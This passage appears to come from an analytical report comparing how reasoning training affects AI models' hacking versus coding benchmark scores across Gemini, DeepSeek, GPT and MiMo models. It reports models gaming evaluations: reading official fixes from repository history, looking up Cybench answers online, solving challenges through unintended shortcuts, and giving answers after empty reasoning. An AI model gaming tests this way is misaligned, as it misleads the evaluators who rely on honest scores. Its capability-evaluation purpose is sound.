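A better test would compare 2.0 Flash with 2.0 Flash Thinking, the experimental reasoning model that Google built on it. Google appears never to have published the hacking scores needed for that comparison. Its list of the models it ran on the key skills benchmark, with the attempts each received, includes 2.0 Flash and 2.0 Pro but not the Thinking version. Google's charts of the effect of thinking cover LiveCodeBench, a mathematics competition and a set of science questions, but not repository coding.

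Google did publish hacking scores for 2.5 Pro and Deep Think. Deep Think explores several hypotheses in parallel before it answers, and its training also differs from 2.5 Pro's. Google used new reinforcement learning techniques to train it on multi-step reasoning and theorem proving, and gave it a collection of good solutions to mathematics problems. None of these additions concerns security, so Deep Think is a useful check on whether better general reasoning improves hacking ability.

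It clearly carried over to competition coding, where the LiveCodeBench score rose by 0.90 in log-odds. There is little evidence that it did so in hacking. The number of medium and hard challenges solved in the older set rose from 12 to 16 out of 26, a gain of 0.62 ± 1.1 in log-odds, which is consistent with either no improvement or a larger one than in coding. Google describes the result as better than previous models but not substantially so, and outside testers reported in interim results that Deep Think's hacking ability was similar to that of earlier models.

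Google revised the challenges in the key skills benchmark, so Deep Think's score cannot be compared directly with 2.5 Pro's original score. Deep Think solved 27 of 48 challenges on the revised set, the same number 2.5 Pro had solved on the original. Google says Deep Think beat 2.5 Pro on the revised set, but the card shows 2.5 Pro's new results only in a chart. The card gives no SWE-bench score for Deep Think, so $D$ against repository coding cannot be calculated.

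### A dozen hard challenges

Gemini 3 Pro raised the score on the hard challenges from 6 of 12 to 11 of 12, or from 50% to 92%. The improvement is less certain than those percentages suggest, because each challenge is worth 8.3 percentage points. If the 12 are a sample of all the challenges that Google might have commissioned at this level, the 95% interval is about 25% to 75% for 6 of 12 and about 65% to 99% for 11 of 12. Narrowing the interval around a 50% score to ten points either side would take about 96 challenges.

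Both models faced the same set. If Gemini 3 Pro solved everything that its predecessors had, plus five more, chance would produce a difference this large between two equally good models about 6% of the time. The improvement is therefore probably real, but its size is very uncertain. It is 2.40 in log-odds, with a margin of ±2.3, and that range includes every plausible gain in coding.

Decisions about what to count matter almost as much. Google found that Gemini 3 Pro had solved two of the 11 challenges through unintended shortcuts. It kept them in the total because its experts thought the shortcuts made the challenges only slightly easier and the model could probably have solved them anyway. Excluding these two solves cuts the gain from 2.40 to 1.10. Including them but using Deep Think's 4 of 12 as the baseline raises the gain to 3.09.

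Gemini 3 Pro was also tested under different conditions from earlier models. It was allowed more than their 40 steps per attempt, and only it could search the web and use a tool for reading long files. Google warns that these differences rule out a strict comparison. Google lists fewer attempts for Gemini 3 Pro (75) than for 2.5 Pro (100), so the number of attempts did not favour the newer model.

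In 75 attempts, even a challenge that a model solves only 1% of the time has a 53% chance of counting as solved.

### Attacks with several stages

Google had expected models to outgrow the key skills benchmark and commissioned a harder version from the same company. Each original challenge tests one bottleneck, such as writing an exploit for a known flaw. The 13 new challenges simulate whole attacks, in which the model might have to scout a network, break into one machine, map what lies behind it and break into another. In preliminary results, Gemini 3 Pro completed none of them.

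Google doesn't name its new test set, but it looks like the same kind of test as Irregular's CyScenarioBench, and the two may overlap. The 0% score also has a wide margin of error, since a model with a 20% chance of completing each attack would still fail all 13 about 5% of the time.

By November 2025, Gemini had become much better at the separate skills that an attack requires but had not shown that it could combine them. Gemini 3 Pro's main weakness may have been inconsistency. Its scores don't establish that it lacked a further skill, such as long-range planning, because failures compound over a long attack, as they may have done on Zero Energy. A model that succeeds at each stage in 10% of attempts would almost certainly solve any single stage within 75 attempts, but would complete a chain of four only about once in 10,000 attempts.

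Outside testers similarly found that Gemini 3 Pro was faster than people at some well-defined work, including tool use and basic reverse engineering, but still did worse on hard tasks than on easy ones. Later models from OpenAI and Anthropic did complete some of the multi-stage attacks in CyScenarioBench.

### Security training and Gemini 4

Gemini models did not improve steadily on every test after Gemini 3 Pro. For its *Cyber Model Arena*, the security company Wiz ran several models through 257 challenges. Using the same agent software, Gemini 3 Pro scored 16.2% and its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 15.5%. Gemini 3.1 Pro did reach Google's cyber alert threshold, but that alone is not evidence of a gain, because 2.5 Pro and 3 Pro had already reached an alert threshold for cyber. *Cyber Alert Threshold Disclosure*, an entry on ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' documents, nevertheless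 treats the alert as a sign that 3.1 Pro is more capable than its predecessor.

In 2026 Google, like OpenAI, began to sell models trained specifically for security. Google DeepMind (2026) reports that Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber was significantly better than the ordinary 3.5 Flash and the newer 3.6 Flash at finding serious flaws in complex software such as the Chrome and Safari browsers. The scores are for single attempts, so repeated tries don't explain the difference. Security training evidently produced a gain that the newer general model lacked.

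Security training may also improve coding and reasoning. According to Vellum's *Gemini 3.8 Flash & 3.8 Flash Cyber Benchmarks Explained*, Google credits rigorous cybersecurity training with part of the coding and reasoning gains in Gemini 3.8 Flash. This applies to both the general model and its restricted Cyber version, because they share a core. If Google is right, security training raises both terms of $D$, so a value near zero no longer suggests that general reasoning caused the gains.

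Google DeepMind publishes coding and security scores side by side for two versions of Gemini 4, Argon (released in October 2026) and Carbon. Two of the five tests here, FrontierSWE 2 and Terminal-Bench 4.0, measure coding, and the other three measure security.

| Test | Gemini 4 Argon | Gemini 4 Carbon | Gain in log-odds | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierSWE 2 | 55.0% | 61.2% | 0.26 | 62.3% |
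| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 57.1% | 65.2% | 0.34 | 59.6% |
| ExploitGym | 42.0% | 54.8% | 0.52 | 34.5% |
| SEC-bench Pro | 83.4% | 88.2% | 0.40 | — |
| CWE-bench | 68.0% | 71.0% | 0.14 | 67.0% |

From Argon to Carbon, the average gain is 0.35 on the security tests and 0.30 on the coding tests, as close to equal as one could expect from five benchmarks. Scores rose most on exploitation and least on CWE-bench, so a comparison using only one security test could have shown a larger gain in either security or coding. Both models came long after Google adopted reasoning training, so the comparison reflects recent progress in general, not the effect of that adoption.

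Claude Opus 5.5 scores about a point higher than Carbon on FrontierSWE 2 but 20 points lower on ExploitGym. Refusals may account for some of the ExploitGym gap, and Carbon leads modestly on Terminal-Bench. Still, the pattern resembles Anthropic's earlier Opus 5, which was strong at coding but lagged at hacking.

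## The same model with more or less thinking: CyberGym and token-budget tests

Giving a model more time to think seems to help it about as much with hacking as with coding. On CyberGym, a test of reproducing known software flaws, thinking raised three models' scores by 3 points or less and GPT-5's by 14. Gains on coding tests are just as uneven, and the benefit of thinking seems to depend more on the model than on the kind of task. On hacking tasks, newer models also benefit from a larger token budget for the whole attempt, but the evidence for coding is mixed.

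### How CyberGym works

*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 1,507 flaws that OSS-Fuzz, Google's automated bug-finding service, found in 188 open-source projects. In the main version of the task, the model gets a description of the flaw, typically 24 words long, and the project's code, with a median of 1,117 files and about 387,000 lines. It writes an input file, runs the flawed program on it, reads the result and tries again.

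An attempt succeeds if the input crashes the flawed version of the program but not the patched one. The second condition rules out crashes with some other cause.

The task requires finding the relevant code in a large project, similar to SWE-bench, and working out exactly which input will reach the flaw, similar to the Nginx test on which o1-preview did so well. Because a crash is enough to pass, *ExploitGym* (2026) classes CyberGym as a test of reproducing vulnerabilities rather than exploiting them.

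When CyberGym was released in June 2025, the best combinations of agent and model scored only about 20%, according to depthfirst's *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1*. The comparison below of the same model with more or less thinking dates from that period, long before Mythos Preview reached 83.1%.

### Thinking on and off

Wang and colleagues ran four models on 300 randomly chosen flaws with thinking on and off, with a limit of 100 rounds of action in both modes. GPT-5's thinking can't be turned off, so they compared its minimal and high reasoning efforts instead.

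| Model | Less thinking | More thinking | Gain in points | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7.7% | 22.0% | 14.3 | 1.22 ± 0.51 |
| Qwen3-235B | 2.7% | 4.7% | 2.0 | 0.58 ± 0.88 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 14.3% | 17.3% | 3.0 | 0.23 ± 0.44 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 17.7% | 19.3% | 1.6 | 0.11 ± 0.41 |

The 95% margins treat the two runs as independent samples, but both runs used the same flaws, so the margins are probably somewhat too wide. Only GPT-5's gain is clearly above zero. Qwen3's gain, though sizable in log-odds, is only six more flaws reproduced (14 instead of 8).

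An earlier version of the paper also counted inputs that crashed the patched program, which can reveal an incomplete patch or a new flaw. On that measure, thinking lowered Claude 3.7 Sonnet's success rate by 2.0 points.

### Why GPT-5 gained so much more

One likely reason is that the Claude models could not think for long. Wang and colleagues gave them a thinking budget of 2,048 tokens, or roughly 1,500 words, and capped Qwen3's whole output at 4,096 tokens. They list no such cap for GPT-5. The Claude models also thought only after a user's message, not after a tool's output, so the researchers turned off the tool-use feature for this comparison. The agent still had to run commands, so the results presumably came back as ordinary messages, which would have let Claude think often but only briefly each time.

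GPT-5 also started from an unusually low score. At minimal effort it solved 7.8% of the full benchmark, less than the 9.4% solved by GPT-4.1, an older model without reasoning training. OpenAI built GPT-5 to reason, so it may work badly when it can't, and part of the 14-point gain may only make up for that. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic designed to work with or without extended thinking, would have had less to make up for. Wang and colleagues add that GPT-5's gain is consistent with its results on other benchmarks, so it is probably not specific to security.

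The model could still reason with thinking off, because the OpenHands scaffold includes a tool that prompts it to write out its progress and plan its next steps.

A model's other behavior can affect its score more than how much it thinks. o4-mini, a reasoning model that solved 68.1% of SWE-bench Verified, reproduced only 2.5% of the CyberGym flaws at medium reasoning effort. It often asked the user for confirmation and then stopped.

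*SWE-Test* (2026), a smaller test in which a model must also find inputs that reach a flaw, hints at where thinking helps. GLM-5.1 succeeded in 25.0% of 60 trials at low effort, 28.3% at medium and 38.3% at high. The gain from low to high is 0.62 in log-odds, with a margin of about ±0.8. Failures to find the way through the code hardly changed, with 13 at low effort and 14 at high. The other failures, which seem to be inputs that did not meet the flaw's conditions, fell from 32 to 23. That would fit the idea that reasoning helps most with the self-contained part of a security task.

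Without feedback from the program, GLM-5.1 scored 6.7%, 3.3% and 18.3% as effort increased. The drop from 6.7% to 3.3% is a difference of only two trials, but the results suggest that high effort can partly make up for not being able to test an idea.

### Models tuned for SWE-bench

Three models that other groups had tuned for SWE-bench did very badly on CyberGym when Wang and colleagues tested them in the same OpenHands scaffold. R2E-Gym-32B reproduced 2.0% of the 1,507 flaws, OpenHands-LM-32B 1.7% and SWE-Gym-32B 0.1%, or one or two flaws. Claude Sonnet 4 reproduced 17.9%. These results suggest that hacking skill is not mostly a by-product of repository coding.

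Wang and colleagues conclude that the specialists generalise poorly, but they did not test the same models before the SWE-bench tuning, so the tuning could have helped, hurt or done nothing. The specialists are also small. Qwen3-235B, a general model with about seven times as many parameters, scored 1.9% with thinking off, and DeepSeek-V3 scored 3.6%. Compared with those scores, only SWE-Gym-32B was unusually weak.

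*Feyospace-v1* (2026) comes closer to the missing control by comparing models that share a starting point or training family, though it tests them on the CTF challenges in NYU CTF Bench. The effect of further training on coding ranged from substantial harm to clear improvement, depending on whether the training examples taught the security reasoning that the challenges require. So repository training can improve hacking performance, but it doesn't do so reliably.

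Narrow tuning may not transfer to other kinds of coding. *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (2026) tests SWE-agent-LM-32B, another model tuned for SWE-bench, on writing individual methods in the Django codebase. Given the task directly, the model scored 66.57 and did not beat the untuned model. Inside an agent scaffold with ten steps it scored 39.62, and it needed 75 steps to reach 63.51. A model this specialised would probably fail at many unfamiliar tasks, so the CyberGym results are weak evidence that coding and hacking are separate skills, and better evidence that a high SWE-bench score can come from something much narrower than general coding ability.

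### Thinking switches on coding tests

The best independent results for coding come from *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026). They tested eight models, seven of which allow reasoning to be turned off, and kept the tasks, prompts and scaffold fixed for each model. For command-line work they used Terminal-Bench 2.1, which has 89 tasks. For repository coding they ran each of 44 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro once at each setting.

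These are the success rates with reasoning off and at the highest setting tested:

| Model | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Gain in log-odds | SWE-Bench Pro, corrected | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 39.3% to 70.8% | 1.32 | 40.9% to 56.8% | 0.64 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 60.7% to 74.2% | 0.62 | 52.3% to 61.4% | 0.37 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 66.3% to 82.0% | 0.84 | 43.2% to 59.1% | 0.64 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75.3% to 75.3% | 0.00 | 50.0% to 50.0% | 0.00 |
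| GLM-5.2 | 58.4% to 71.9% | 0.60 | 50.0% to 43.2% | −0.27 |
| Inkling | 42.7% to 37.1% | −0.23 | 43.2% to 54.5% | 0.46 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 65.2% to 69.7% | 0.20 | 56.8% to 72.7% | 0.71 |

The margin on any single gain is large, about ±0.6 on Terminal-Bench and ±0.85 on SWE-Bench Pro.

The original test had a serious flaw, since a project's history can contain the official fix. GPT-5.6 Sol read that fix on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and on 75.0% at the highest. For the corrected version, Sun and colleagues removed the history and restricted network access, and Sol's score at the highest effort fell from 77.3% to 59.1%. Across the seven models, thinking appears to add an average of 0.84 in log-odds in the original version, compared with 0.36 in the corrected one. More than half of the apparent benefit of thinking may therefore have come from finding answers.

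The results could also understate how much thinking helps with coding. Sun and colleagues followed SWE-Bench Pro's rule that a correct solution costing more than $5 counts as a failure, and Terminal-Bench has a time limit for each task. A model that thinks for longer is more likely to exceed both limits.

Thinking helps a model far more when it can't take actions. On AIME 2026, a set of competition math problems answered in a single reply, GPT-5.6 Terra went from 7.3% to 97.0% with more thinking. An agent can try a command and read the result instead of working it out first. On tasks that GPT-5.6 Luna solved at every setting, it averaged 21.5 calls with reasoning off and 5.4 at low effort, which made the "off" setting more than four times as expensive. CyberGym agents can also try commands and read the results, which probably helps explain why thinking added so little for most of them.

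Two other studies show how much the effect varies. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) tested models on agent tasks, not all of them coding. It compared no reasoning with high effort for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Sonnet 4 and Opus 4.1, and low with high effort for o4-mini. Higher effort did not improve accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons. But in *GameASG-Bench* (2026), where models build games, DeepSeek V4 Flash solved 7 of 47 tasks at low effort and 19 at high. At maximum effort it solved 18, using 37% more reasoning tokens than at high.

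### Hacking and coding gains side by side

| Test | Models | Average gain in points | Average gain in log-odds | Range in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | 4 | 5.2 | 0.53 | 0.11 to 1.22 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 7 | 10.4 | 0.48 | −0.23 to 1.32 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, corrected | 7 | 8.8 | 0.36 | −0.27 to 0.71 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, original | 7 | 17.5 | 0.84 | −0.11 to 1.57 |

Thinking raised coding scores by more percentage points than CyberGym scores. The difference nearly disappears in log-odds, because most CyberGym scores were close to zero, where a gain of a few points is a large change in log-odds. $D$, the security gain minus the coding gain in log-odds, is +0.05 against Terminal-Bench and +0.17 against the corrected SWE-Bench Pro, each roughly ±0.7. It would be −0.31 against the original SWE-Bench Pro.

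These averages are weak evidence because no model appears in both the security and the coding rows, the coding models are about a year newer, and the CyberGym average falls to 0.31 without GPT-5.

Comparing models from the same developer is more informative. GPT-5 gained 1.22 on CyberGym, and the three GPT-5.6 models gained an average of 0.93 on Terminal-Bench and 0.55 on SWE-Bench Pro. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained 0.23 on CyberGym and Sonnet 4 gained 0.11, while Sonnet 5 gained nothing on either coding test. In Anthropic's own results, extended thinking also didn't improve the Claude 4 models' scores on SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's models seem to depend on thinking for both hacking and coding, and Claude models for neither, so these results don't show a benefit specific to hacking.

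### Larger budgets for the whole attempt

A token budget limits the total number of tokens a model reads and writes during an attempt, including commands and their output. Raising it lets the model keep working longer, whether or not it thinks more between steps.

*Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, from the British AI Security Institute (AISI), describes tests that AISI and Irregular ran on their own private security tasks. They compared models released before November 2025 with models released that month. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns, and both condensed earlier work to fit in the model's memory. The newer models could productively use budgets 10 to 50 times larger than testers usually allow.

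The success rate rose roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Older models also improved, but by less.

AISI's runs averaged about $10 each at the 50-million-token limit, and none reached $60. Irregular's runs averaged under $1 for easier challenges and up to $20 for medium and most hard ones, with a few approaching $100. As the budget grows, the cost per success falls at first but eventually rises, because the extra money mostly prolongs attempts that have already gone wrong.

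AISI cautions that the samples were too small to give precise success rates, and that it can't fully separate the model's contribution from the scaffold's. The curves count all successes up to a given budget, so they can never fall, which partly determines the direction of the main result. The difference between older and newer models is more informative.

Other security tests suggest that the benefit depends on the model and the task:

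- *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) reports that one model gained almost nothing on Cybench when testers doubled its limit from 2.5 to 5 million tokens, although it had been hitting the limit on about 81% of its failed tasks. A single doubling is a weak test. AISI's own illustration, a model that goes from 5% at 2 million tokens to 30% at 50 million, works out at about 5 points per doubling.
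- *CyberGym-E2E* (2026), an extended version of CyberGym, reports a substantial gain when the time limit rose from 30 to 60 minutes and a smaller one from 60 to 90. The second step is also smaller on a logarithmic scale, so this fits AISI's pattern.
- *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) finds that larger budgets raised Cybench scores, though very unevenly across models. On a defensive benchmark, where the agent investigates attacks, extra spending bought no meaningful improvement.

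AISI points to results from METR suggesting that the same scaling may not hold for all software engineering tasks. *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026) summarises a study of eight leading models on SWE-bench Verified in which accuracy peaked at intermediate token use. AISI tested the effect of raising the token limit, whereas this study measured how many tokens the models used. Agents use more tokens on hard problems and on attempts that go badly, so the runs that use the most tokens can fail most often even if a higher limit would help.

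Task length may explain more than whether the tasks involve hacking. Most SWE-bench Verified tasks should take an engineer less than an hour, so a huge token budget can add little. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that performance on much longer command-line tasks, such as those in Terminal-Bench 3.0, kept improving when DeepSeek extended the model's context to a million tokens. A fair comparison would give the same models the same series of budgets on hacking and coding tasks that take people equally long.

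### What turning thinking off leaves in place

A model with thinking switched off keeps what reinforcement learning taught it, so these tests measure the value of the extra tokens and not the whole effect of the training. The thinking settings are often a product of that training themselves. DeepSeek trained V4.1-Flash with an effort number $b$ between 1 and 100 in its instructions, and subtracted a penalty from the reward for long reasoning:

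$$r^{\text{len}} = -\min\left\{C_{\max},\; k(b)\,\frac{\ell}{L_{\text{norm}}}\right\}, \qquad k(b) = k_0\, e^{-(b - b_{\min})/\tau}$$

The penalty grows with $\ell$, the length of the reasoning in tokens, relative to a standard length $L_{\text{norm}}$, and is capped at $C_{\max}$. The coefficient $k(b)$ shrinks as the requested effort rises, so the penalty for long reasoning is smaller at high effort. The algorithm compares each answer only with others at the same effort, so the model learns to get the best result it can at every length. In DeepSeek's public service, "low" means an effort of 50 and "max" means 100, and both use the same weights.

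A small gap in scores between more and less thinking could mean that reasoning training worked so well that the model now needs few words to reason, which is quite plausible for Claude.

Separating the effect of training from the effect of thinking requires varying both. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) does this for a coding benchmark called DeepSWE. It plots score against tokens used, with a curve for each stage of reinforcement learning and a point on each curve for each effort setting. Changing the effort moves the model along one curve, while further training moves it to another. The report presents the result as a gain in token efficiency from reinforcement learning. Comparing the finished model with thinking on and off would not show this gain.

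## Open-weight models before and after reasoning training

Open-weight models have published parameters, so anyone can train a base model further and test it before and after with the same tools. This is the closest thing to a controlled experiment on reasoning training. On DeepSeek's V3-Base, reasoning training raised competition coding scores far more than repository coding scores, but outside testers did not publish separate hacking scores for the models with and without it. In other studies, hacking scores rose quickly when developers trained models on security tasks. There is much less evidence on whether training on code or mathematics alone would raise hacking scores.

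### V3 and R1

V3 and R1 both started from V3-Base, which has 671 billion parameters. V3 also had some reinforcement learning, so the two models differ in the kind of training they received. The table gives coding scores from *DeepSeek-R1* for V3, R1-Zero (trained by reinforcement learning alone), and the four stages of R1. In the imitation stages, the model learned to reproduce written-out examples.

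| Model | LiveCodeBench | Codeforces rating | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| V3 | 36.2% | 1134 | 42.0% |
| R1-Zero | 50.0% | 1444 | 43.2% |
| R1 after first imitation stage | 57.5% | 1534 | 39.6% |
| R1 after first reinforcement stage | 63.5% | 1687 | 44.6% |
| R1 after second imitation stage | 64.6% | 1746 | 45.6% |
| R1, finished | 65.9% | 2029 | 49.2% |

From DeepSeek-V3 to R1, the log-odds of success rose by 1.23 on LiveCodeBench and 0.29 on SWE-bench Verified. The contrast was sharper for R1-Zero, which scored 13.8 points higher than V3 on LiveCodeBench and 1.2 points higher on SWE-bench Verified. The smaller gains on SWE-bench Verified may reflect how little software engineering DeepSeek included in its reinforcement learning, rather than a limit of the method.

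R1's two reinforcement learning stages together added nearly the same amount on LiveCodeBench (0.31) as on SWE-bench Verified (0.35). Most of R1's lead over V3 on LiveCodeBench appeared after the first imitation stage, which used only thousands of examples. Reinforcement learning also contributed to that early lead, because DeepSeek taught models using reasoning that its other models had discovered through reinforcement learning.

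### Outside tests of DeepSeek's models

METR tested V3 and R1 on long tasks that a model has to carry out by itself. *DeepSeek-V3 Evaluation Results* (2025) puts V3 level with the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. *DeepSeek-R1 Evaluation Results* (2025) puts R1 slightly above o1-preview, which OpenAI released three months after that Sonnet. The 76 tasks in the R1 test include cyberattacks, AI research and general software engineering, but METR combines them into one result. On a separate set of AI research tasks, R1 did only marginally better than V3.

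These are small gains for a model that had risen almost 900 points on Codeforces. One likely reason is that R1 was bad at using tools, which DeepSeek listed among the model's limitations and expected to fix in the next version. CTF tasks require tools throughout, so R1 could have become much better at reasoning through the puzzles without solving many more of them.

The American institute that had tested o1, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), was renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. CAISI tested R1 and two later DeepSeek models, but not the original V3. The scores below come from NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*. R1-0528 is a May 2025 update of R1, and V3.1 is an August 2025 model whose thinking can be turned on or off. CVE-Bench tests whether a model can exploit known flaws in web applications.

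| Test | R1 | R1-0528 | V3.1 | Log-odds gain, R1 to R1-0528 | Log-odds gain, R1-0528 to V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | 16.7% | 35.5% | 40.0% | 1.01 | 0.19 |
| CVE-Bench | 26.7% | 36.0% | 36.7% | 0.43 | 0.03 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 25.4% | 44.6% | 54.8% | 0.86 | 0.41 |

Between R1 and its update, $D$ (security gain minus coding gain) is +0.15 with Cybench, with a 95% margin of about ±1.1, and −0.43 with CVE-Bench. Both values are negative for the step to V3.1. These results show no sign that hacking scores gained more than repository coding scores as DeepSeek improved its models, and exploitation scores gained less.

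Better tool use probably explains much of the gain from R1 to R1-0528. R1 scored 25.4% on SWE-bench Verified in CAISI's test, about half the 49.2% that DeepSeek reported. DeepSeek had used Agentless, a scaffold that leads the model through fixed steps instead of having it operate tools freely. Claude Opus 4, which could already use tools well, scored only about six points lower in CAISI's test than in Anthropic's. If R1-0528 mainly learned to handle an agent scaffold, its scores on Cybench and SWE-bench should have risen together, as they did.

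Answers found online don't seem to have distorted the DeepSeek results. NIST checked the Cybench attempts for looked-up solutions and found three by GPT-5, one by o3, and none by R1 or R1-0528.

Hacking and coding skills can be only loosely connected in reasoning models. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss scored higher than DeepSeek's V3.1 on Cybench (49.5% vs. 40.0%) but lower on SWE-bench Verified (42.6% vs. 54.8%).

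CAISI's first report on DeepSeek, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, found that its models trailed American models most in software engineering and hacking. For the later DeepSeek V4 Pro, the gaps in these two areas were about equal. V4 Pro scored 32% on a set of CTF tasks, compared with 71% for GPT-5.5, and 44% on PortBench, a private software engineering test, compared with 78%. In log-odds, GPT-5.5 led by 1.65 on the CTF tasks and 1.51 on PortBench. It led by only 0.40 on SWE-bench Verified, where scores were close to the ceiling. If CAISI had used only that public benchmark to measure coding, DeepSeek would have seemed to lag mainly in hacking.

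### Training on contest problems, and on security knowledge

Smaller studies can isolate the effect of reinforcement learning better than a comparison of two releases can. In *DRIVE*, Zhu, Cai and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model, to imitate answers from R1-0528, then applied reinforcement learning on contest problems.

| Test | After imitation | After reinforcement | Relative gain | Gain in log-odds |
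|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCode 08-11 | 60.2% | 69.9% | 16.1% | 0.43 |
| LiveCode V5 | 59.4% | 69.7% | 17.3% | 0.45 |
| LeetCode weekly contests | 57.8% | 65.3% | 13.0% | 0.32 |
| Codeforces weekly contests | 11.5% | 18.2% | 58.3% | 0.54 |

The 58% gain on Codeforces looks far larger than the others mainly because the model started so low. It went from solving about four of the test's 33 problems to solving about six. The four gains are similar in log-odds. They are also smaller than the gains reasoning training would give a model that hadn't had any, because this model had already learned reasoning from R1-0528.

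Success depended heavily on the choice of training problems. When Zhu and colleagues trained on all 175 problems in a set instead of only the hard ones, the LeetCode score fell from 57.8% to 29.6%. Reinforcement learning on contest problems can therefore hurt performance on other contest problems, so it may not improve hacking either. *DRIVE* measures only competition coding.

*Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a Cisco security model that comes close to the opposite case. Cisco had already made an ordinary chat model from an 8-billion-parameter base model trained on a large amount of security text. Yang and colleagues made a reasoning model from the same base, first by imitation learning and then by reinforcement learning.

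The reasoning model did better than the chat model on eight of ten security tests. It scored 4.9 points higher at matching reported flaws to standard categories of weakness, 8.8 points higher on a newer version of the same task, and 13.3 points higher at extracting attackers' techniques from descriptions. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, it scored 79.9% and the chat model scored 82.3%, a difference well within the margin of error.

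Security scores appear to have improved more than coding scores here, but the security tests measure analysis and knowledge. Most are multiple-choice or classification questions, and none requires the model to break into anything. The training also favoured security. More than a quarter of the imitation examples were about security, and the reinforcement stage covered instruction following, security and mathematics but not programming.

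The model may not have needed to reason to do well on some of these tasks. Early in the project, a model trained with reinforcement learning gave correct answers after empty or meaningless reasoning, in some cases just the word "No". Yang and colleagues had to add a penalty to make it write real reasoning. A CTF task that takes dozens of commands would be much harder to pass without real reasoning.

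### MiMo-V2.6

Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) covers both coding and hacking, and includes an experiment that separates imitation from reinforcement learning. The company released two models, Pro with about a trillion parameters and Flash with 310 billion. In the main reinforcement learning run, 68% of the tasks were coding and 4% were security. Like CyberGym's tasks, the security tasks required the model to reproduce a known flaw.

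During the run, Pro's score on DeepSWE, a test of long software projects, rose from 58.4% to 72.6%, and Flash's rose from 48.7% to 65.7%. Xiaomi also charts scores on its own security benchmark throughout the run and describes a steady improvement. The text doesn't include a starting score, so $D$ over the run can't be calculated from the text alone.

The finished models have scores on many more tests. The table compares them with their predecessor and with GPT-5.6 Sol.

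| Test | V2.5 Pro | V2.6 Flash | V2.6 Pro | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE | 19.0% | 67.9% | 71.9% | 73.0% |
| ProgramBench (coding) | 12.5% | 26.0% | 26.5% | 25.0% |
| MiMo Code Bench | 40.4% | 61.2% | 63.2% | 59.3% |
| CyberGym | 40.0% | 95.1% | 94.0% | — |
| SEC-bench Pro | 17.7% | 47.5% | 66.3% | 79.1% |
| ExploitBench | 16.6% | 25.3% | 47.9% | 78.5% |
| ExploitGym | 0.2% | 6.0% | 17.8% | 30.3% |

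Xiaomi's V2.6 Pro scored 3.16 log-odds higher than V2.5 Pro on CyberGym, a larger gain than on any of the coding tests (0.93 to 2.39). But Xiaomi trained the model to do almost exactly what CyberGym tests, and the tasks in both the training and the benchmark came from OSS-Fuzz. Xiaomi also corrected faults in CyberGym's checks, so these scores aren't comparable with those of other developers. On ExploitBench, which tests more than reproducing a crash, the gain was about 1.5, within the range of the coding gains.

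Coding scores are a poor guide to exploitation ability. V2.6 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol score almost the same on DeepSWE and ProgramBench, but Sol leads by 30 points on ExploitBench. This may be because OpenAI trained Sol on more security work or because Sol has more knowledge of the software involved.

In the cleaner experiment, Xiaomi trained Qwen3.5-9B, a small model from another company, to imitate MiMo's work on coding, security and other tasks. It then used reinforcement learning to train separate copies, each in one domain. The "mini" benchmarks contain the same kinds of tasks as the matching training sets.

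| Test | Original | After imitation | After reinforcement | Log-odds gain from imitation | Log-odds gain from reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 60.0% | 61.1% | 66.2% | 0.05 | 0.22 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 32.0% | 44.6% | 47.6% | 0.54 | 0.12 |
| MiMo Code Bench (mini) | 19.5% | 51.6% | 59.9% | 1.48 | 0.34 |
| MiMo Cyber Bench (mini) | 5.7% | 31.3% | 47.0% | 2.02 | 0.67 |

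The two mini benchmarks are the fairest pair to compare. Reinforcement learning raised the security score by twice as much as the coding score, even though Xiaomi used about 1,000 security tasks and 3,000 coding tasks. $D$ is +0.33 for reinforcement learning and +0.54 for imitation. This shows that a small model can learn to reproduce flaws very quickly when trained on that skill. But each copy trained on the skill that its test measures, so the results don't show that general reasoning training favours hacking.

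On both mini benchmarks, imitation produced at least three quarters of the gain. Pro already scored 58.4% on DeepSWE when the reinforcement learning run began, so about three quarters of its improvement over V2.5 Pro came from earlier stages. Attributing the whole difference between two releases to reinforcement learning would greatly exaggerate its direct effect, even if some of the imitated examples came from models trained with it.

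### Does training on code carry over to hacking?

Skill in repository coding is clearly not enough to reproduce security flaws. Before Xiaomi's training, Qwen3.5-9B solved 60.0% of SWE-bench Verified but only 5.7% of the security tasks. The poor CyberGym results of models tuned for SWE-bench also support this, though less clearly.

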